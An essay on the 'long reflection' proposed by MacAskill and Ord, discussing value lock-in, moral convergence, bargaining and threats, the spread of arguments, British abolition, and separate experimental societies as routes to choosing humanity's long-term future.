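The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord want humanity to set aside a period for moral inquiry, called the long reflection, before it does anything it can't undo. *What is existential security* quotes Ord's plan, in which humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophes that would destroy its potential, then reflects, and only then sets out to achieve that potential. Formulalessness' *Reading List Preview* (2022) quotes him as saying that the aim is a final answer to which future would be best. If moral questions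 have no true answers, the aim is the answer people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection, or the best available compromise between them if they wouldn't converge.

Ord guesses that the reflection should last for centuries or more. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects statements in which MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, or perhaps a million years of reflection. The expansion of the universe would keep carrying galaxies out of reach during the wait, but Ord's *The precipice* (2020) estimates the loss at only about one part in five billion each year. That comes to one part in 500,000 over 10,000 years, and 0.02% over a million years.

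During this time people would avoid commitments such as settling other stars or building civilisation around one moral theory. They could still improve things that seem good on almost any moral view, such as knowledge, empathy and the ability to cooperate. In a 2018 Future of Life Institute interview, *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, MacAskill says it would be reckless to tell AI systems to find out what is right and then do it. He would have the systems offer arguments, and perhaps new kinds of experience, while people made the judgements or handed them over very gradually.

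It is less clear who those people would be. Ord compares the reflection to the Renaissance, in which most people alive at the time took no part. Formulalessness, a blogger, worries that the people who join a long debate will be those who enjoy reflecting, and that they may lose sympathy for anyone who disagrees but has reflected less. The first people to take up an unusual idea are rarely typical. For example, the average computer user in 1970 had little in common with the average user today.

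People would come to the debate with values they already hold. Biological selection has shaped many of their desires, and culture has added others, often in packages. For example, someone may hold a view about animals mainly because it belongs to a religion they accepted for other reasons. If minds could run on computers, selection might also continue during the debate. Suppose ten billion people each have one vote, and ten million of them make a thousand copies of themselves. If each copy could vote too, the copies alone would outnumber everyone else without anyone having changed their mind.

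### Reflecting before values set

Value lock-in would end the reflection before it produced an answer. MacAskill compares present society to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may cool into something beautiful or deformed. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), from the philosophy blog Crooked Timber, quotes his view that if lock-in is coming anyway, people should push for values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory".

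A society might therefore lock in a way of reflecting instead of a set of conclusions, as *Is optimal reflection competitive with extinction risk* proposes. The two differ, but less than they seem to, because the society must still decide who may speak, what counts as a good reason and when the debate is over. If it admits only arguments from scripture, or only arguments about pleasure and pain, it has settled much of the answer in advance. The methods that protect these rules from value drift would also protect any mistakes in them.

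Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that humanity couldn't begin such a reflection without making the choices it was supposed to postpone. Removing the risk of nuclear war might take a world government, and whether to have one is the kind of question the reflection is for. So is whether to improve human intelligence so that people can reason better, or to extend their lives so that they see the debate finish.

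Stocker also expects people to break the agreement. Humanity as a whole would lose very little by waiting, but a group that waits while another leaves for the stars could lose nearly everything. He thinks that once everyone knows this, nobody will expect the reflection to last, which gives each group more reason to leave early. Preventing that might take authoritarian government. This objection is strong when the groups are rivals, but weaker if some authority can already stop ships from leaving. A longer reflection is also less likely to finish. If there were a 0.1% chance each year that someone broke out, a reflection of 300 years would have a 74% chance of finishing, and one of 10,000 years would have a chance of about 1 in 22,000.

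Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, points out that a future run by careful, modest altruists has already avoided most of what could go wrong. The worst outcomes are more likely if events pass a point of no return before such people have any control. MacAskill considers a well-organised long reflection very unlikely, though he thinks people can make it more likely.

### Whether people would agree

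Many moral disputes are partly disputes about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different effects on society. Assadi suggests that much of the disagreement between a socialist and a conservative may also be factual, in which case better social science would bring their views closer. Closer views would also make it easier for people to agree to stop competing, because people who want the same things have less to fight about.

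Forethought accepts this but thinks people's values differ more than they now appear to. Almost everyone values health and wealth, because these help with almost any aim. Once people have as much of them as they can use, they have to decide what health and wealth are for. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks satisfied preferences matter would both cure malaria. With enough power over minds, the first might choose unbroken bliss in which people hardly want anything, and the second might see that as a disaster.

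People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their values may move further apart as they do more. Similarly, two hikers who leave the same hut in different directions are still close after ten metres but may be far apart after 100 miles.

Pressure to conform hides some disagreement too. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the United States government pushed it hard to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. If nobody had to please a stronger neighbour, differences like this might return.

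Past moral progress may not show that people converge on good values, because people judge history by the values it gave them and would probably see progress wherever it had led. Forethought adds that liberal values may have spread because of who won particular wars, or because they suited industrial economies. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect the trend to continue once machines do all the work.

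### If there are moral facts

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, careful inquirers might come to agree about ethics as they have about much of physics. MacAskill hopes that very well-informed people with plenty of time would find the correct moral view, and says he would become more doubtful that there is one if they didn't.

Believing the truth might not be enough to change an agent's values. Forethought argues that if moral facts exist, they would probably strike most people as strange, since nothing guarantees that they match what people already want. Selection helps little here, because it rewards accurate beliefs mainly where mistakes harm the believer.

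Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs motivate by themselves. If they do, people can stay comfortable by avoiding finding out what is right, as someone might skip a lecture about how much she should give to charity. If they don't, she can attend the lecture, agree with all of it and still keep her money. In that case, a whole society could reach the right moral view without changing how it acts.

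Agreement would be more likely to change behaviour under a form of realism in which people directly notice that an experience is good by having it. Very different minds could then be drawn towards the same experiences. Forethought takes this possibility seriously but warns against confidence in it. The best experiences might also be available only to minds so unlike ours that nobody would seek them out of self-interest.

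### If there are no moral facts

Moral anti-realists deny that there are moral facts independent of what people think or want. On one such view, it is good for me to promote whatever I would want after ideal reflection. Moral conclusions are then more likely to motivate me, because they are based on my own concerns. But you may want different things after ideal reflection, without either of us having made a mistake.

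Forethought argues that even people who came to accept the same theory would probably disagree about how to apply it. Two people who both want to create as much pleasure as possible still have to decide which experiences are best, and what kind of brain or machine produces them most efficiently. If there were twenty such questions, and the two had a 90% chance of agreeing on each, they would agree on all of them only 12% of the time. These disagreements matter much only if a slightly different answer loses most of the value in the other person's view, as Forethought thinks it might.

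People would also have to choose how to reflect. When an intuition conflicts with a simple theory, one person gives up the intuition, while another gives up the theory. Anyone who says one of these methods is objectively correct accepts much of what the anti-realist rejected.

Forethought therefore doubts a common intermediate view, that humans would converge with each other but not with aliens or AI systems. Shared human nature seems too vague to settle such exact questions. Either something about the world leads all kinds of minds to agree, or humans will probably disagree with each other too.

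### Bargaining over what remains

People who never agree can still trade. Forethought imagines a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He can buy most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because he cares about the coins much more than their owners do. People can trade for moral reasons in the same way. If most people want an ordinary good life near home and a minority wants as many happy beings as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies. Both would get nearly everything they wanted.

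Even people who want the same resources can sometimes share them. Suppose one group values only bliss, another values only wisdom, and each owns 50 planets. If each thinks a planet of blissful and wise people is 90% as good as its own ideal, they can fill all 100 planets with such people, and each gets the equivalent of 90 ideal planets instead of 50. Two groups that each demand exclusive worship of a different god may have much more in common but much less to trade, because nobody can satisfy both.

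MacAskill once suggested dividing the universe equally among ten billion people, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and letting them trade. He thought the result would be pretty good, though possibly worse than if people found a correct answer, if there is one.

The outcome of bargaining depends on who has power when it starts. Suppose one person in a million reaches the right moral view and wants to act on it. In a population of ten billion, 10,000 such people would be able to bargain for it. If a council of twenty owned everything, the chance that it included even one of them would be about 1 in 50,000.

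Threats could ruin the arrangement. If Bob hates cruelty to animals and Alice doesn't care about it, she can threaten to torture animals unless he gives her some of his galaxies. If she carries out such threats in two galaxies out of a hundred, and Bob thinks each of the two is fifty times as bad as a good galaxy is good, then for him they outweigh the other 98. Forethought isn't sure that everyone would accept laws against threats, since those who gain from making threats would lose.

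Trade has nevertheless made MacAskill more hopeful. He once thought that if humanity survived, the future would on average achieve less than 1% of its possible value. The arguments in Forethought's essay, which he co-wrote, raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and he lowered it to between 5% and 10% after closer analysis.

### Arguments compete too

Selection also acts on beliefs, because people pass some on more often than others. Ord writes that truth is "only one contributor" to an idea's ability to spread and stick. An argument may also spread because it is easy to remember, because it flatters those who hear it, or because powerful people pay others to repeat it. Forethought mentions an extreme possibility, an idea that people are likely to adopt if they merely consider it, and which then discourages them from thinking further.

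In *Will MacAskill*, a 2022 podcast interview by Dwarkesh Patel, MacAskill calls the pull of good moral arguments "a weak force". Patel asks whether a long reflection would then be dangerous. If today's values are unusually good through luck, a thousand years of change might carry them back towards the average.

A weak but steady force can shape values over many generations if the other forces have no steady direction. Suppose chance makes a society's values better or worse by about one unit each generation, while good arguments improve them by 0.05 units. Over many generations, the random changes partly cancel out while the improvements add up. But if flattery also makes values worse by 0.1 units each generation, it outweighs the improvements and values tend to get worse.

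| Generations | Chance that values end up better, with good arguments and luck | The same chance with flattery added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 48% |
| 100 | 69% | 31% |
| 400 | 84% | 16% |
| 2,500 | 99% | 1% |

At 25 years each, 400 generations take 10,000 years, about as long as MacAskill's debate. The numbers are invented, but they show why length alone can't justify a long reflection, since a longer debate makes things worse if the steady forces favour bad arguments.

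Stopping outside competition removes some of these forces. A country no longer has to believe its wars are just in order to fight them well. But officials still compete for promotion, speakers still compete for attention, and a ruler may reward people for explaining why she deserves to rule.

### The abolition of slavery

Abolition is the most encouraging case for people who think arguments matter. For most of history, slavery was common and few people called for ending it entirely. Aristotle, who thought hard about ethics, defended it. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, after decades of campaigning by people who mostly had nothing to gain. In his interview with Patel, MacAskill lists abolition among the gains humanity could have lost.

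Historians have long disagreed about why the British abolition campaign succeeded. Some emphasise economic interest, arguing that Parliament was freer to listen because the Caribbean sugar colonies were becoming less important to Britain. Others reply that the slave trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it, which makes moral conviction a more likely cause. Enslaved people also fought for their own freedom, most successfully in Haiti. *What We Owe the Past* calls MacAskill's understanding of history naive and uses his account of British abolition as its example.

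Argument may have changed opinion in Britain, but many other countries gave up slavery under British pressure, so abolition there is weaker evidence that argument shapes values. If the strongest naval power of the time had been committed to slavery, the same arguments might have spread much less.

These explanations can all be partly true. A moral argument could have persuaded many people and still have failed if slavery had mattered more to Britain's economy. Stocker similarly worries that if a society could only reach the long reflection by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AI systems, its philosophers might find reasons to excuse this, as Aristotle did for slavery.

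The victims of future wrongs may also be less able to resist. Forethought points out that people gained rights partly by protesting and going on strike, which chickens can't do. Designers could make digital workers who never complain and sincerely enjoy serving, so a debate that relies on victims to speak up would leave them out.

### Helping good reasons win

Ord thinks a culture of rigorous debate makes an idea's truth matter more to whether it spreads. Suppose each person who accepts a sound argument passes it on to 1.1 others, while each person who accepts a flattering one passes it on to 1.3. After ten rounds, the ratio of people accepting the flattering argument to people accepting the sound one has grown more than fivefold. If public criticism persuades a fifth of the people who would have accepted the flattering argument to reject it, its rate falls to 1.04 and the sound argument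 spreads faster. Critics can have this effect without convincing everyone, as long as they are free to speak and people hear them before passing the argument on.

Voting rules matter as well. Forethought notes that people may vote to show loyalty to their group, which is harder to do with a secret ballot. It also distinguishes asking people what they want from asking them what they think is right. A farmer might want to keep using cheap digital workers but admit, if asked, that he probably shouldn't, so his vote would depend on which question he was asked.

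MacAskill suggests an assembly, perhaps chosen at random, to look after future people. Thirty years later, a panel would judge its decisions, and the members' pensions would depend on the verdict. Another panel would later judge the first one. He doubts that the scheme would work but would like a country to try it. The method suits predictions better than values, since an assembly could earn a good verdict by teaching the next generation to admire it.

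### One debate or many experiments

People could try out different ways of life in separate societies instead of holding one debate for everyone. Strong defences or a central authority could protect each society from conquest, though the societies might still compete for members or ideas. Assadi would call even this a chosen future, provided somebody set up the competition on purpose.

Having separate societies makes sense if no single answer exists. Stocker draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that genuine goods can be incompatible. Athens gave many of its citizens a say in politics, while Sparta demanded discipline and military service from its citizens. If both ways of life are worth choosing, settling on a final answer would eliminate one of them.

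They also make it less likely that everyone shares the same mistake. Suppose each society has a 30% chance of finding a very good way to live. With ten independent societies instead of a single world society, the chance that at least one finds it rises to 97%. The others could then learn from it, if they recognised what it had found. But having more societies also makes an atrocity more likely. If each has a 5% chance of committing one, the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 40%. A central authority would therefore have to protect people inside each society, at least by ensuring that anyone can leave, as well as the borders between societies.

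Letting people leave brings back a mild form of selection. Societies that attract newcomers grow, and people may move for low taxes or pleasant weather rather than moral reasons. A society can also keep its members by teaching children that life elsewhere is wicked. Even a fair experiment shows only what a way of life leads to, and people still have to decide whether that is good. For example, a visitor to Sparta could see how its soldiers lived without learning whether courage matters more than freedom.

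Debate and experiment therefore depend on each other. Prospect's review of MacAskill's book favours a society that values moral exploration and lets different opinions compete, rather than one that commits entirely to a particular morality. Separate societies would give people in such a debate something to observe, and those who lost the argument somewhere to live. The authority protecting these societies would have to adopt fixed rules against conquest, threats and cruelty before the argument about values was settled.
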